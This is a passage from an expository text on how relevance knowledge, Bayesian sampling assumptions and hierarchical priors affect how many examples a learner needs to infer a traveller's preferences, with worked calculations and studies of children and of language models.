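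The second derivation is a deduction, so a false bias leads to confident mistakes, as it did for the assistant that assumed departure time determines acceptance. In *Shift of Bias As Non-Monotonic Reasoning*, Grosof and Russell (1990) address this by writing the bias as a set of defaults with priorities. The assistant could start with the default "directness determines acceptance". If the traveller then accepts a cheap direct trip but refuses an expensive direct one, the assistant would fall back on a weaker default, "directness and price together determine acceptance". Like Utgoff and Mitchell's test, this works only when an observation contradicts the default.

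### How many examples the knowledge saves

Mahadevan and Tadepalli (1994), in *Quantifying Prior Determination Knowledge Using the PAC Learning Model*, measure how many examples such knowledge saves. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard introduced by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. The learner receives random examples with correct answers and must produce a rule that probably has a low error rate on further cases from the same source. Mahadevan and Tadepalli treat prior knowledge of any sort as removing rules from the hypothesis space, then count the rules that remain.

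The count matters for the following reason. Suppose an error rate of up to 10% is acceptable. A bad rule, one with a higher error rate, gives the right answer on a random trip with a probability below 0.9, so the probability that it fits m random examples is below 0.9ᵐ. If the space contains |H| rules, the probability that any bad rule fits all the examples is below |H| × 0.9ᵐ. Once this is under 5%, the learner can choose any rule that fits and be 95% confident that it is good enough. For an error rate ε and a permitted probability of failure δ, the following number of examples is always sufficient:

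m = (1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

If a trip has ten two-valued features, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of trip and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. With an error rate of 10% and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 7,128 examples. If the learner knows which three features determine the answer, only eight combinations and 2⁸ = 256 rules remain, and about 86 examples are enough.

The formula gives a high estimate of the examples needed, because it has to hold however common or rare each kind of trip is. If all 1,024 kinds are equally common, a learner with no relevance knowledge can memorize answers and will have seen about nine tenths of the kinds after roughly 2,500 random trips. Relevance knowledge still saves many examples, because a learner that knows which three features matter needs only about 39 to be 95% sure of having seen all eight combinations of those features, if the combinations are equally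 common.

A learner may know that three of the ten features determine the answer, but not which three. There are 120 ways to choose three features from ten, so there are at most 120 × 256 = 30,720 rules, and 134 examples are enough. With 10,000 features, the number of examples needed rises only to 344. By this measure, most of the benefit comes from knowing that few features matter, and finding out which ones takes relatively few extra examples.

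Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, prove a similar result for a more realistic setting. A person compares pairs of options, sometimes inconsistently, and the learner uses the comparisons to estimate a reward function that adds up weighted features. Without further assumptions, the best achievable error after n comparisons of options with d features is proportional to d/n. If only k features have any weight, the error is proportional to k log(d/k)/n, even when the learner does not know which k they are. With 1,000 features of which ten matter, the numerator drops from 1,000 to about 46, ignoring constant factors.

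The difficulty is computational, since a learner that tried every set of ten features out of 1,000 would have to fit more than 10²³ models. Yao and colleagues show that a more practical method comes close to the best rate if the compared options vary in suitable ways. The method penalizes the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. It also improved predictions on data from people's comparisons of language models' answers.

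Knowing which features matter is worth far more than the 48 examples it saves in these results (86 instead of 134), because the guarantees apply only to new cases from the same source as the examples. On the traveller's old route, every direct trip was cheap and every trip with a change was expensive. An assistant that knows directness determines acceptance needs one acceptance and one refusal there to learn the rule "accept direct trips", which also works on the new route. An assistant that knows only that some single feature determines acceptance cannot tell directness from price on the old route, even after 100,000 bookings. The PAC guarantee still holds for it, because "accept direct trips" and "accept cheap trips" both make no errors on that route. Similarly, Yao and colleagues measure error on the comparisons in the data, where a learner's error does not increase if it credits the wrong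 one of two features that always vary together.

### Where relevance knowledge can come from

Relevance knowledge saves many examples, but a learner can get that knowledge from examples only to a limited extent. Mahadevan and Tadepalli give a short argument for this limit. Suppose a task is infeasible for a learner that starts with weak knowledge, but feasible with stronger knowledge. If the learner could feasibly acquire the stronger knowledge from the weak knowledge and examples, it could do that first and then learn the task, so the task would be feasible after all. The stronger knowledge must therefore be infeasible to learn from that starting point. In particular, a learner that starts with no knowledge cannot feasibly learn the knowledge that makes an otherwise infeasible task feasible.

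A little background knowledge can be enough, though. A learner that knows the answer depends on three features, but not which three, can identify them if the features vary separately in the examples.

Telling the learner about the rule runs into the same limit as giving examples, because there are too many possible rules for any reasonable number of bits to single out an arbitrary one. The sentence "only directness, price and departure time matter" leaves just 256 of the 2¹⁰²⁴ rules, but it can be this short only because the speaker and the learner share a language with short descriptions for rules that depend on few features. Most of the other rules have no description much shorter than a list of 1,024 answers. Where such a language exists, Mahadevan and Tadepalli recommend using it. Asking an expert "do you know any attribute that determines language?" is more useful than asking which language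 a particular person speaks.

### Which weaker assumptions still help

Small changes in the wording of a determination can greatly change how many examples a learner needs. Mahadevan and Tadepalli compare several versions of "nationality determines language" for a world in which people can have several nationalities and speak several languages. Under the strictest version, any two people who share a nationality speak exactly the same languages. This is absurd, because if Giuseppe is both Italian and American, all Italians and all Americans must speak exactly the languages he does.

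The same problem arises when trips have several purposes, such as work, a family visit or a concert, and the traveller has several requirements, such as a quiet coach or space for luggage. The table applies Mahadevan and Tadepalli's results to a hypothetical case with eight purposes, five possible requirements and about a million (2²⁰) distinguishable trips. It gives the size of the hypothesis space in bits (the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible rules). The number of examples that suffice grows in proportion to this size, apart from a small constant.

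| Assumption | Bits | Does learning stay feasible as the problem grows? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 million | No |
| Trips that share any purpose have identical requirements | At most 40 | Yes |
| Each purpose has its own requirements, and a trip has those of all its purposes | 40 | Yes |
| Trips with exactly the same purposes have identical requirements | 1,280 | Only if there are very few purposes |
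| If one trip's purposes include all of another's, so do its requirements | 80 to 1,280 | Only if there are very few purposes |
| Trips that share a purpose share at least one requirement | 4.2 to 5.2 million | No |

"Feasible" here means that the number of examples grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of a trip's description. In the third row, someone who has learned what the traveller needs for work and for a concert can work out the requirements for a trip that combines them. In the fourth row, each of the 256 combinations of purposes may have its own requirements, and every additional purpose doubles the number of combinations. The last assumption hardly helps. Even if all trips had the same single purpose, it would establish only that they share one requirement, and would leave the other four unconstrained for each of a million trips.

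The assumptions that tolerate exceptions do better. An extended determination justifies a generalization after some fixed number of matching examples greater than one. A partial determination requires uniformity close to 1 and allows exceptions of any kind. Mahadevan and Tadepalli prove that both stay feasible as long as the number of exceptions grows no faster than a fixed power of the description length. If the ten-feature traveller's answer depends on three known features, but any five of the 1,024 kinds of trip can be exceptions, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ possible rules instead of 256. The formula then gives 385 examples instead of 86, still far below 7,128.

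But "close to 1" is a strict condition. Among a million trips, 400 evenly spread exceptions correspond to a uniformity of about 0.9992, since a pair can fail to match if either trip is an exception. The birds' 0.91 is far lower. The condition has to be this strict because the theorem guarantees any error rate the user chooses, on any mixture of cases, including one made up mostly of exceptions. An assistant that is allowed to be wrong one time in ten could ignore rare, scattered exceptions, but it would do badly during a rail strike, when the exceptions all come at once. The analysis also assumes that every example shows the correct answer, so an exception is a trip that the traveller really does treat differently, not one where the traveller pressed the wrong button.

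### When every feature matters

Sometimes all ten features affect the answer. Knowing which features combine with which can then replace knowing which ones matter. Suppose the traveller's answer depends only on how convenient and how affordable the trip is. Convenience depends on comfort and arrival time, comfort depends on directness and crowding, and so on down to features that the assistant can observe. This is a tree of determinations, with the answer at the root and the observable features at the leaves. The assistant knows the shape of the tree, but not how each pair combines, and it never observes the traveller's judgements of comfort or convenience.

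With ten leaves and two branches at each junction, the tree has nine junctions. Each junction combines two yes-or-no values into one, which it can do in 16 ways, so there are at most 16⁹ = 2³⁶ rules, and 280 examples are enough. An eleventh feature adds one junction and about 28 examples. Without the tree, 7,128 examples are needed, and an eleventh feature almost doubles that number because it doubles the number of kinds of trip. *Tree-Structured Bias* (Russell, 1988) states the general result that the tree reduces the size of the hypothesis space from doubly exponential to singly exponential in the number of features. The number of examples needed therefore grows only linearly with the number of leaves. The tree implies that these ten features determine the answer, but knowing only that does not reduce the number of examples needed.

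However, even with enough examples, a learner may be unable to find a rule that fits them in a reasonable time. Mahadevan and Tadepalli explain that learning with a known tree from random examples is as hard as learning arbitrary logical formulas. An efficient method for learning such formulas would also break cryptographic systems such as RSA, and most computer scientists believe that no efficient method can break them. The difficulty comes from the hidden judgements. When the traveller refuses a trip, the assistant cannot tell whether the reason was comfort, arrival time or price, and the number of possible explanations multiplies with each example.

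The problem becomes tractable if the learner can also choose a case and ask for the answer, which is called a membership query. Tadepalli and Russell (1998) prove this in *Learning from Examples and Membership Queries with Structured Determinations*. In their method, the assistant finds out how directness and crowding combine by asking about all four combinations of the two. It holds everything else fixed at values where comfort decides the answer, such as a low price and a good arrival time. At a very high price, all four answers might be "no" and the assistant would learn nothing, so it uses the random examples to find settings where the answer changes. Mahadevan and Tadepalli describe an earlier program by Tadepalli that learned trees with a few dozen nodes to almost 100% accuracy. ID3, a standard program with no knowledge of the tree, reached at most 75% on the same data.

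A learner can even discover the tree itself by asking questions, if nothing in it is hidden. *The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) studies people whose preference about one attribute depends on the value of another, such as a traveller who wants a window seat by day and an aisle seat at night. If each attribute has two values and depends on at most one other attribute, the learner needs at most 2n + e log₂ n questions for n attributes and e dependencies, or about 50 for ten attributes with nine dependencies. Allowing the person to have no preference in some cases doubles the number. Another method handles attributes that depend on several others, but the learner must show someone a complete model of the preferences and ask whether it is correct, which few travellers could answer.

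The positive result for hidden judgements does not extend to structures in which one feature feeds into several junctions. For example, departure time might affect both how convenient a trip is and whether an employer will pay for it. The structure is then a directed acyclic graph, a network without loops, rather than a tree, and the assistant can no longer vary convenience through departure time while holding affordability fixed. Tadepalli and Russell show that no efficient method can learn all such structures, even by asking questions, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. This is a worst-case result, and a traveller's preferences are unlikely to be that complex. Still, knowing what depends on what is not always enough to make a preference learnable.

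## Priors and assumptions about how the examples were chosen

So far, a record of only accepted trips has been of no use for finding out what a traveller cares about. Yet most people who saw a colleague take three trips, all direct and all in the morning, would begin to suspect that the colleague wants direct morning trains. They would drop that suspicion if they learned that the company's booking site lists only direct morning trains. The trips are the same in both cases, but the explanation of how they got into the record is different. Bayesian models of generalization include that explanation in the calculation.

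### From three trips to a probability

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over hypotheses. It also needs a likelihood for each hypothesis, which is the probability of seeing these particular examples if the hypothesis is true. Multiplying prior by likelihood and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior, the learner's probabilities after seeing the examples. To judge a new case, the learner adds up the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that include it. This last step is called hypothesis averaging, and it lets the learner avoid relying on a single hypothesis.

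The psychologist Roger Shepard used a model of this kind in 1987 to explain how people and animals generalize from a single example. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, recount how Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended it to several examples in 2001. The extension assumes strong sampling, meaning that the examples are random draws from the concept itself. If a hypothesis h covers |h| kinds of case, all equally likely, the likelihood of n independent examples is

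P(examples | h) = 1/|h|ⁿ if h includes all of them, and 0 otherwise.

The alternative is weak sampling, in which someone picks the examples without regard to the concept and the learner finds out whether each one belongs to it. Every hypothesis that fits the examples then has the same likelihood, so the examples can only rule hypotheses out.

Suppose the assistant considers three hypotheses and gives each a prior of one third: the traveller accepts any trip (8 kinds), any direct trip (4 kinds), or only direct morning trips (2 kinds). After three direct morning trips, the likelihoods under strong sampling are 1/512, 1/64 and 1/8, a ratio of 1 : 8 : 64.

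| Direct morning trips observed | Any trip | Direct | Direct and morning | Chance that a direct evening trip is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| 1, strong sampling | 14% | 29% | 57% | 43% |
| 2, strong sampling | 5% | 19% | 76% | 24% |
| 3, strong sampling | 1% | 11% | 88% | 12% |
| Any number, weak sampling | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% |

Under the size principle, smaller hypotheses that fit the examples become more probable relative to larger ones, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. If the traveller would take any trip, three direct morning trips in a row would be a coincidence. Each further direct morning trip makes the evening trip look less acceptable, even though the traveller has never refused one in the evening.

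### The same choices from different options

Real bookings rarely fit either assumption exactly, because the traveller chooses, but from a list that someone else has drawn up. Suppose the traveller picks at random among the acceptable trips on the list. The likelihood then depends on how many acceptable kinds the list contained. With three direct morning trips and equal priors as before, the results are:

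| What the list contained | Any trip | Direct | Direct and morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight kinds | 1% | 11% | 88% |
| Morning trips only | 6% | 47% | 47% |
| Direct morning trips only | 33% | 33% | 33% |

In the middle row, the traveller passed over morning trips with a change, which is evidence that they prefer direct trips. No evening trips were available, so the choices don't show whether the traveller minds evenings. In the last row, every hypothesis predicts the choices equally well, so the result is the same as under weak sampling. An assistant that stores the traveller's bookings but not the search results they were chosen from cannot tell which row applies.

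### Children notice what someone passed over

Small children take the available options into account when they work out what someone likes. In *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People*, Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010) had three- and four-year-olds watch a puppet, Squirrel, take five red discs out of a box. Some children saw a box that held only discs. Others saw a mix of discs and blue flowers, in which either 50% or 18% of the toys were discs. The experimenter then set out a disc, a flower and a yellow cylinder, asked the child which one Squirrel liked, and repeated the test with other toys.

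*The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) reports that children chose the target toy an average of 0.96 times out of two when the box held only the target, 1.29 when half the toys were targets and 1.67 when 18% were. Guessing would average 0.67. The theory predicts this order because a squirrel with no preference is certain to take five discs from a box of only discs, but would take five in a row about one time in 32 from the half-disc box and one time in 5,300 from the 18% box.

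The Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others* describes a second experiment, with toddlers aged 18 to 24 months. An adult took five toys of one type from a box and played with them. That type made up either 18% or 82% of the box. The toddlers inferred a preference only when the type was scarce, even though the adult chose it consistently and obviously enjoyed it in both cases.

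Lucas and colleagues explain these results with a model that economists use to predict purchases of cars and telephone services. Each option has a utility u, which is the sum of the values the chooser puts on its features, and the probability of choosing option i is

P(i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

where the sum runs over everything on offer. A learner who assumes this can apply Bayes's rule to a series of choices and infer the values. Unlike a rule that accepts or rejects, the model allows preferences of different strengths, and it lets people sometimes choose the option they like less, a complication that needs its own treatment later.

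The model implies that children should also be sensitive to the strength of preferences. Lucas and colleagues report an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which 31 preschoolers saw a puppet choose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. Although the puppet had picked B more often, 86% of the children inferred that the puppet liked A better. Lucas and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ma and Xu in which 16-month-olds watched an adult pick a boring toy six times. The infants later offered the adult a boring toy in 44% of cases if exciting toys had outnumbered boring ones, and in 9% if there had been only boring toys.

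Children also have views about which objects and people a preference extends to. Lucas and colleagues describe experiments by Fawcett and Markson in which two-year-olds who shared an adult's taste in toys relied more on that adult's opinion of a hidden toy than on the adult's opinion of a hidden food. In *When Choices Are Not Personal*, Diesendruck, Salzer and colleagues found that preschoolers took one demonstrator's choices to show only that person's preference.

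It is less clear that the children are calculating anything. In *Do infants and preschoolers quantify probabilities based on proportions?*, neither 12-month-olds nor three- and four-year-olds beat chance when they had to use the proportions of objects in two boxes to judge which sample was more favourable. Those children had to reason in the opposite direction, from the box to the sample, and some may have found the procedure confusing, since only 71% of the preschoolers succeeded even in a version that required no proportions. But a child could do fairly well in Kushnir and colleagues' experiment just by noticing that Squirrel ignored a lot of flowers. Its results are stronger evidence that children attend to rejected options than that they apply Bayes's rule to them.

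### Why the size principle still needs a prior

The smallest rule that fits a record of accepted trips allows only the kinds of trip already in it, so the size principle on its own works against generalizing. Suppose the assistant gives all 256 rules the same prior, assumes strong sampling, and sees three accepted trips of one kind. The probability that the traveller would accept a trip of another kind falls from 50% to about 23% for each of the other seven kinds, regardless of how closely it resembles the first.

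The number game, a standard experiment on generalization, makes the separate roles of prior and likelihood easy to see. A computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100, and the player sees a few accepted numbers and judges which others belong. *Bayesian models of inductive learning* (Griffiths, Tenenbaum and Kemp) describes the judgments of 20 people. Given only 60, people spread their guesses widely. Given 60, 80, 10 and 30, they settled on multiples of 10, and given 60, 52, 57 and 55, they favoured numbers close to those.

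The range contains 50 even numbers and ten multiples of 10, so after the examples 60, 80, 10 and 30, the size principle favours "multiples of 10" over "even numbers" by a factor of 5⁴ = 625. It also favours "multiples of 10 except 50 and 70" over "multiples of 10" by a factor of about 2.4, because the rule with exceptions covers only eight numbers. Hardly anyone finds that rule plausible. In the model, this is because it has a very low prior or is missing from the hypothesis space.

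Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, used the number game to compare people with o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. For each of 255 sets of one to four examples, they asked o1-mini about every number from 1 to 100, ten times. They then removed parts of the Bayesian model to see which ones mattered for matching people's answers and which mattered for matching o1-mini's. The table gives the average divergence between the Bayesian predictions and the answers, where 0 means identical.

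| Version of the Bayesian model | People | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, standard settings | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Complete, best-fitting settings | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| No size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Most probable hypothesis only, no averaging | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Hypothesis with the highest likelihood only, no prior | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The prior and the averaging account for most of the model's fit to people's answers. Removing the size principle slightly improves the fit compared with the standard settings, which is a problem for the view that the principle is central to human generalization. The language model's answers look more like those of a learner with a size principle and no prior. Given the single example 43, it accepted little besides 43. Maximum likelihood gives the same result, because the smallest hypothesis containing 43 is the interval from 43 to 43. The version of o1-mini that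 Bazigaran and Sohn tested is far behind current models, so the result is more useful as an illustration of this failure than as a finding about language models in general.

### How closely people follow the size principle

Experiments designed to detect the size principle find it, but often in a weak form. In *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, Navarro, Dry and Lee asked 22 students questions such as which temperatures a bacterium could survive, given a few temperatures at which it had survived. The students then saw more examples and judged again. Under strong sampling, extra examples within the same range should make people more doubtful about temperatures outside it. The students' estimates fell by only 2.3 percentage points on average.

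A second experiment, with 20 people, varied the story. In one version, a local guide hands over samples of delicious fruit, which suggests strong sampling. In the other, the participant gathers fruit more or less at random. The average drop was 3.0 points, and the choice of story made no detectable difference. However, Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people obeyed the size principle more often when the experimenter made strong sampling explicit, though still not consistently. A hint in a cover story may be too subtle to have this effect.

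Navarro and colleagues describe each person with a mixture of the two assumptions. A fraction θ of the examples are draws from the concept, and the rest carry no information about its size:

P(example | h) = θ/|h| + (1 − θ)/|X| if h includes the example, and 0 otherwise

where |X| is the number of possible cases. A few participants had a θ near 1 and some a θ near 0, with many at modest values in between. If the assistant sets θ to 0.2, the three trips give "any trip" 15%, "direct" 25% and "direct and morning" 60%. It takes 17 trips to become 99% sure of the narrowest rule, compared with seven under strong sampling. So a cautious learner still gets there eventually, unless θ is exactly 0.

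Peterson and Griffiths tested the principle using similarity judgments instead. If each feature acts as a hypothesis about which things belong together, features that fewer things share should add more to similarity. For example, two birds that are both attracted by shiny objects should seem more alike than two birds that both have wings. Peterson and Griffiths estimated each feature's weight in people's similarity ratings and compared it with the number of objects that had the feature. The average correlation was −0.43 across 15 categories of words and −0.63 across 17 further sets. For five sets of photographs, with features taken from a neural network, it ranged from −0.32 to −0.48.

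The relationship is in the predicted direction in nearly every set, but its strength varied widely for no apparent reason, even between two sets of fruit. Some of the larger correlations also rest on very little data. The correlation of −1.00 for one set of fish comes from only two features with any weight, and two points always lie on a line. Peterson and Griffiths also cite a derivation by Navarro and Perfors in which the same pattern arises without random sampling, because a learner looking for features that group similar things together will give more weight to small groups. Finding the size principle in people's judgments therefore doesn't prove that they assume strong sampling, and none of these tests concern preferences.

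### Can a modeller fit anything?

A long-standing objection to Bayesian models of the mind is that the modeller chooses the hypotheses, the prior and the likelihood, and can adjust them until the model matches whatever people did. This is easy to do in the traveller example. An assistant that assumes strong sampling and starts with equal priors reaches probabilities of 1%, 11% and 88% after three trips, and so does one that assumes weak sampling and starts with those percentages as its priors.

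The two assistants differ after other numbers of trips. The first assigns the narrowest rule a probability of 57% after one trip and 98% after six, while the second stays at 88% throughout. Navarro and colleagues used this kind of difference to separate priors from sampling assumptions, by having each participant judge the same cases after several different numbers of examples. Two participants gave similar judgments after three observations and then diverged as they saw more, as one would expect if a difference in sampling assumptions had at first cancelled out a difference in priors. This answers part of the objection, but each participant's curve was still fitted with two adjustable numbers, and the experimenters had chosen the hypothesis space.

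Lucas and colleagues have a better defence in one respect. Their model of the Squirrel experiment has a single adjustable number, which makes little difference to the predictions, and a simple version of a rival theory, in which people eliminate options one feature at a time, could not reproduce many of the basic results. But the objection does apply to how they explain choices from a box of identical toys. The model treats these choices as uninformative, but children leaned slightly towards the target. Lucas and colleagues improved the fit by adding an unseen alternative, such as Squirrel taking nothing. This addition can at least be tested, because the leaning should disappear if children know that Squirrel has to take something.

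Lucas and colleagues made a similar adjustment when modeling an experiment by Repacholi and Gopnik, in which an adult showed delight at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers. Most 14-month-olds offered the adult crackers anyway, while 69% of the offers by 18-month-olds were broccoli. Lucas and colleagues suggest that infants begin with the simpler hypothesis that everyone likes the same things and give it up as they see people disagree. Their simulation also predicted that offers of crackers would rise before falling, which the data did not show. Giving the simpler hypothesis a prior of 90% brought the predictions closer to the data.

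Testing a model on judgments not used to fit it is a stricter check. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, had a language model propose hypotheses for the number game in English, fitted the prior to people's ratings, and predicted ratings left out of the fitting. The predictions were close, but they were clearly worse when the hypotheses were written in Python instead, even with a fitted prior. So at least some hypothesis spaces fail, although the ratings were averages over only eight people.

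Success on such tests would show what people assume when they generalize, but not whether those assumptions are true, which matters more for an assistant. Bayes's rule gives the consequences of a prior and a sampling assumption even when they are bad. Experience with other cases independently supports some priors, but a prior that merely reproduces human judgments also reproduces their errors.

### When the sampling assumption is false

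Suppose the assistant's own search filter shows the traveller only direct morning trips, but the assistant treats the bookings as free choices from the whole timetable. It gives the narrowest rule a probability of 88% after three bookings and 99.9% after ten, even if the traveller would happily take any trip. It then has a strong reason to keep the filter on. The bookings justify only dropping rules that exclude direct morning trips, such as "only trips with a change". The remaining rules should keep the relative probabilities they had at the start.

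The opposite mistake is less serious because the assistant's confidence in a wrong rule does not grow with every booking. If the assistant assumes weak sampling when the traveller really did choose from the full timetable, it keeps each rule's probability at one third and still gives a direct evening trip a 67% chance of being acceptable. It ignores useful evidence and may book an evening train for someone who has been avoiding them.

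Treating related examples as independent also inflates confidence. Navarro and colleagues imagine someone learning how strong beer is from two Victoria Bitters, a Tooheys New and a Coopers Pale Ale, all about 4.5% alcohol. Four independent draws would be good evidence that beer is always about that strong, but these four are all Australian, and the Belgian beer Duvel is 8.5%. Similarly, if the traveller's three trips were all for one conference, they may reflect a single decision. Counting them as one example gives the narrowest rule a probability of 57% instead of 88%.

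Strong sampling also assumes that a person chooses evenly among all acceptable options, but people with favourites do not. If a traveller who accepts any direct trip takes a morning one four times out of five, three morning trips are unsurprising, and the probability of "direct and morning" drops to about 65%. Estimating how likely such habits are requires a theory of how the person chooses.

An assistant that doesn't know how the trips came about can include that uncertainty in the calculation. Suppose it starts by giving equal probability to two possibilities, that the traveller chose from the full timetable and that a filter had removed everything except direct morning trips. After the three bookings, the probabilities are 25% for "any trip", 27% for "direct" and 48% for "direct and morning". More bookings of the same kind can't raise the last figure above 50%, because even a hundred direct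 morning trips are just as likely with a filter as with a strict traveller. To become more certain, the assistant has to find out what was on the list, or offer a direct evening train and see whether the traveller takes it.

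## Learning from other cases what kind of rule to expect

So far, the assistant's prior has come from its designer. A travel agent with a thousand past clients has another source, because those clients are evidence about what the next one will be like. Goodman illustrates this kind of evidence with bags of marbles. Someone empties several bags from a stack and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white ones. If the first marble from the next bag is black, it is reasonable to think the whole bag is black, although one marble on its own would be weak evidence for that. The conclusion rests on an overhypothesis, which is a general belief about what kinds of hypotheses are likely. Here, it is the belief that each bag in the stack holds marbles of a single colour, which may differ from bag to bag.

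### Three levels of knowledge about bags

Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, show how a learner can get such a belief from data. Their model has three levels:

- Level 1 is the proportion of each colour in each bag.
- Level 2 describes the stack as a whole. The base rate β is the average proportion of each colour, and the concentration α measures how mixed the bags are. If α is low, nearly every bag is close to a single colour. If α is high, every bag has roughly the same mixture as the stack.
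- Level 3 is a prior over α and β, which the modeller sets before the learner opens any bag.

The learner infers levels 1 and 2 together from the marbles it sees. If it already knew α and β, and k of the n marbles it had drawn from a bag were black, the probability that the next one is black would be

P(next is black) = (αβ + k) / (α + n)

where β is the base rate of black. The prior works like α imaginary marbles that the learner has already drawn from the bag, a fraction β of them black.

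Suppose half of all marbles are black, so β is 0.5. Before the first draw from a new bag, the probability of black is 50% whatever α is. After one black marble, it depends heavily on α:

- If bags have proved uniform (α = 0.1), it is (0.05 + 1)/1.1, or about 0.95.
- If bags have proved mixed (α = 10), it is (5 + 1)/11, or about 0.55.

When α is 10, it takes a hundred black marbles in a row to reach the confidence that one black marble gives when α is 0.1.

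In practice the learner does not know α and has to average over its possible values. Kemp and colleagues gave their model 20 marbles from each of 20 bags, of which 10 were all black and 10 all white. After seeing one black marble from a new bag, the model predicted that 99% of the marbles in that bag were black. A version with α and β fixed in advance predicted 75%, the same as if it had not seen the other 20 bags.

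People make similar distinctions. In an experiment by Nisbett and colleagues, participants imagined meeting one member of an unknown island tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. They concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin, but estimated that far fewer were obese. Many explained that members of a tribe are alike in skin colour but differ in weight.

### How toddlers learn that names go with shapes

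By the age of two, children who hear a new name for an object extend it to other objects of the same shape rather than those of the same colour or texture. Kemp and colleagues wanted to explain how children could learn this "shape bias". Their main evidence was a 2002 study by Smith and colleagues, who taught 17-month-olds four made-up names, such as "zup", over eight weeks. Each name went with two objects of the same shape but different size, texture and colour.

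The children then chose among three objects that matched an example in shape, texture or colour respectively, so guessing would pick the shape match 33% of the time. They picked it 88% of the time when the example came from a category they had learned, and 70% of the time when both the name and the object were new. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the figures were 66% and 65%. Children of that age do not normally pass the test with new objects. The training also increased the number of object names the trained children used outside the laboratory.

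The model reproduces this pattern and explains why two objects per name were enough. One object per name would not show whether things with the same name vary. Many objects for only a couple of names would teach a child a lot about those names but little about names in general. When Kemp and colleagues gave the model 64 marbles divided equally among different numbers of bags, its confidence that bags are uniform was highest with two marbles from each of 32 bags.

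Smith and colleagues gave another group of children the same objects without names, saying only "here is one, here is another". These children chose the shape match for familiar objects but not for new ones. This result does not fit the model, in which names should not matter as long as the learner knows which objects belong together. Kemp and colleagues suggest that the children may not have known which objects belonged together. Names may also play a special role that the model leaves out.

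### A determination with a probability attached

"Each bag holds marbles of one colour" is a determination, because the bag fixes the colour. The concentration α measures how close the stack comes to a strict determination. As α approaches zero, the probability that two marbles from the same bag match approaches 1, its value under a strict determination. At α = 0.1, they match about 95% of the time. Davies called this matching rate uniformity.

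A hierarchical learner spreads its belief over many values of α, unlike the deductive assistant, which was certain of a false determination. A white marble in a mostly black bag makes higher values more probable without contradicting anything. The model also has a separate α for each feature, so the learner might conclude that bags are uniform in colour but contain both glass and metal marbles.

Several overhypotheses can fit the same bags. If every bag so far has been all black or all white, "each bag is one colour" and "each bag is black or white throughout" fit equally well. If we then draw a green marble from a new bag, only the first lets us predict the colour of the rest of that bag, which would also be green.

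### From bags to people

The same model applies to a travel agent's clients if each client's direct trips form one bag and that client's trips with a change form another. Accepted trips are black marbles and refused trips are white. In the earlier example, half the past clients accepted only direct trips and half accepted only trips with a change, so every bag is uniform. If the agent sorts the trips by departure time instead, the bags are mixed. The agent therefore learns a low α for directness and a high one for departure time. When a new client accepts one direct morning trip, the agent can be confident that the client will accept other direct trips, but has learned almost nothing about the client's preferred departure time.

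What carries over from past clients here is that directness matters, but not whether a new client wants a direct train or a stop. With reward functions, the prior can express this through the average weight that past clients put on a feature and how much the weights vary. Some hypothetical cases:

| Feature | Average weight | Variation between clients | What to expect of a new client |
|---|---|---|---|
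| Low price | Positive | Small | Wants it about as much as others do |
| Comfort | Positive | Large, but rarely negative | Wants it, but how much is unknown |
| Directness | Near zero | Large | Cares about it, but may want it or avoid it |
| Seat colour | Near zero | Near zero | Does not care |

An agent who looks only at averages will miss the difference between directness and seat colour. So will one who pools all bookings without recording who made them, because the clients who want a stop cancel out those who want direct trains. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that the usual way of training language models on people's ratings pools the ratings in this way. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, a single reward function can only satisfy the majority every time or everyone about half the time.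 They propose labelling each rating with an anonymous code for the person who gave it. The code shows which ratings came from the same person, information that the toddlers may have lacked when they heard no names.

### Learning a prior over reward functions

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018) tested whether experience with other goals helps a learner infer a new one in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations. In their demonstrations, an agent in simulated houses walked to an object or carried it to another room. The learner used a neural network to turn images into rewards.

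Training used 1,004 tasks. For each one, the method adjusted the network slightly to fit a few demonstrations, then measured how well the adjusted network explained other demonstrations of the same task. It then changed the network's starting parameters so that future adjustments would do better on this measure. The resulting starting parameters act as a prior, because a few demonstrations can move the network only to nearby reward functions.

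The table gives the success rates on new tasks. Except in the last row, the learner had five demonstrations.

| Starting point | Houses seen in training | New houses |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 65.4% | 76.5% |
| Trained to fit all earlier tasks on average | 60.8% | 73.3% |
| Trained to adapt quickly | 77.3% | 82.6% |
| Trained to adapt quickly, before any demonstration | 20.7% | 25.3% |

Fitting the average of earlier tasks worked worse than learning from scratch. The last row shows that the useful prior contained little about any particular goal, so the demonstrations were still needed. In a simpler navigation game, learning from scratch caught up after about 20 demonstrations. The method assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones.

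These were different tasks rather than different people. More recent work applies similar ideas to people's preferences between language models' answers, usually with a reward function of the form

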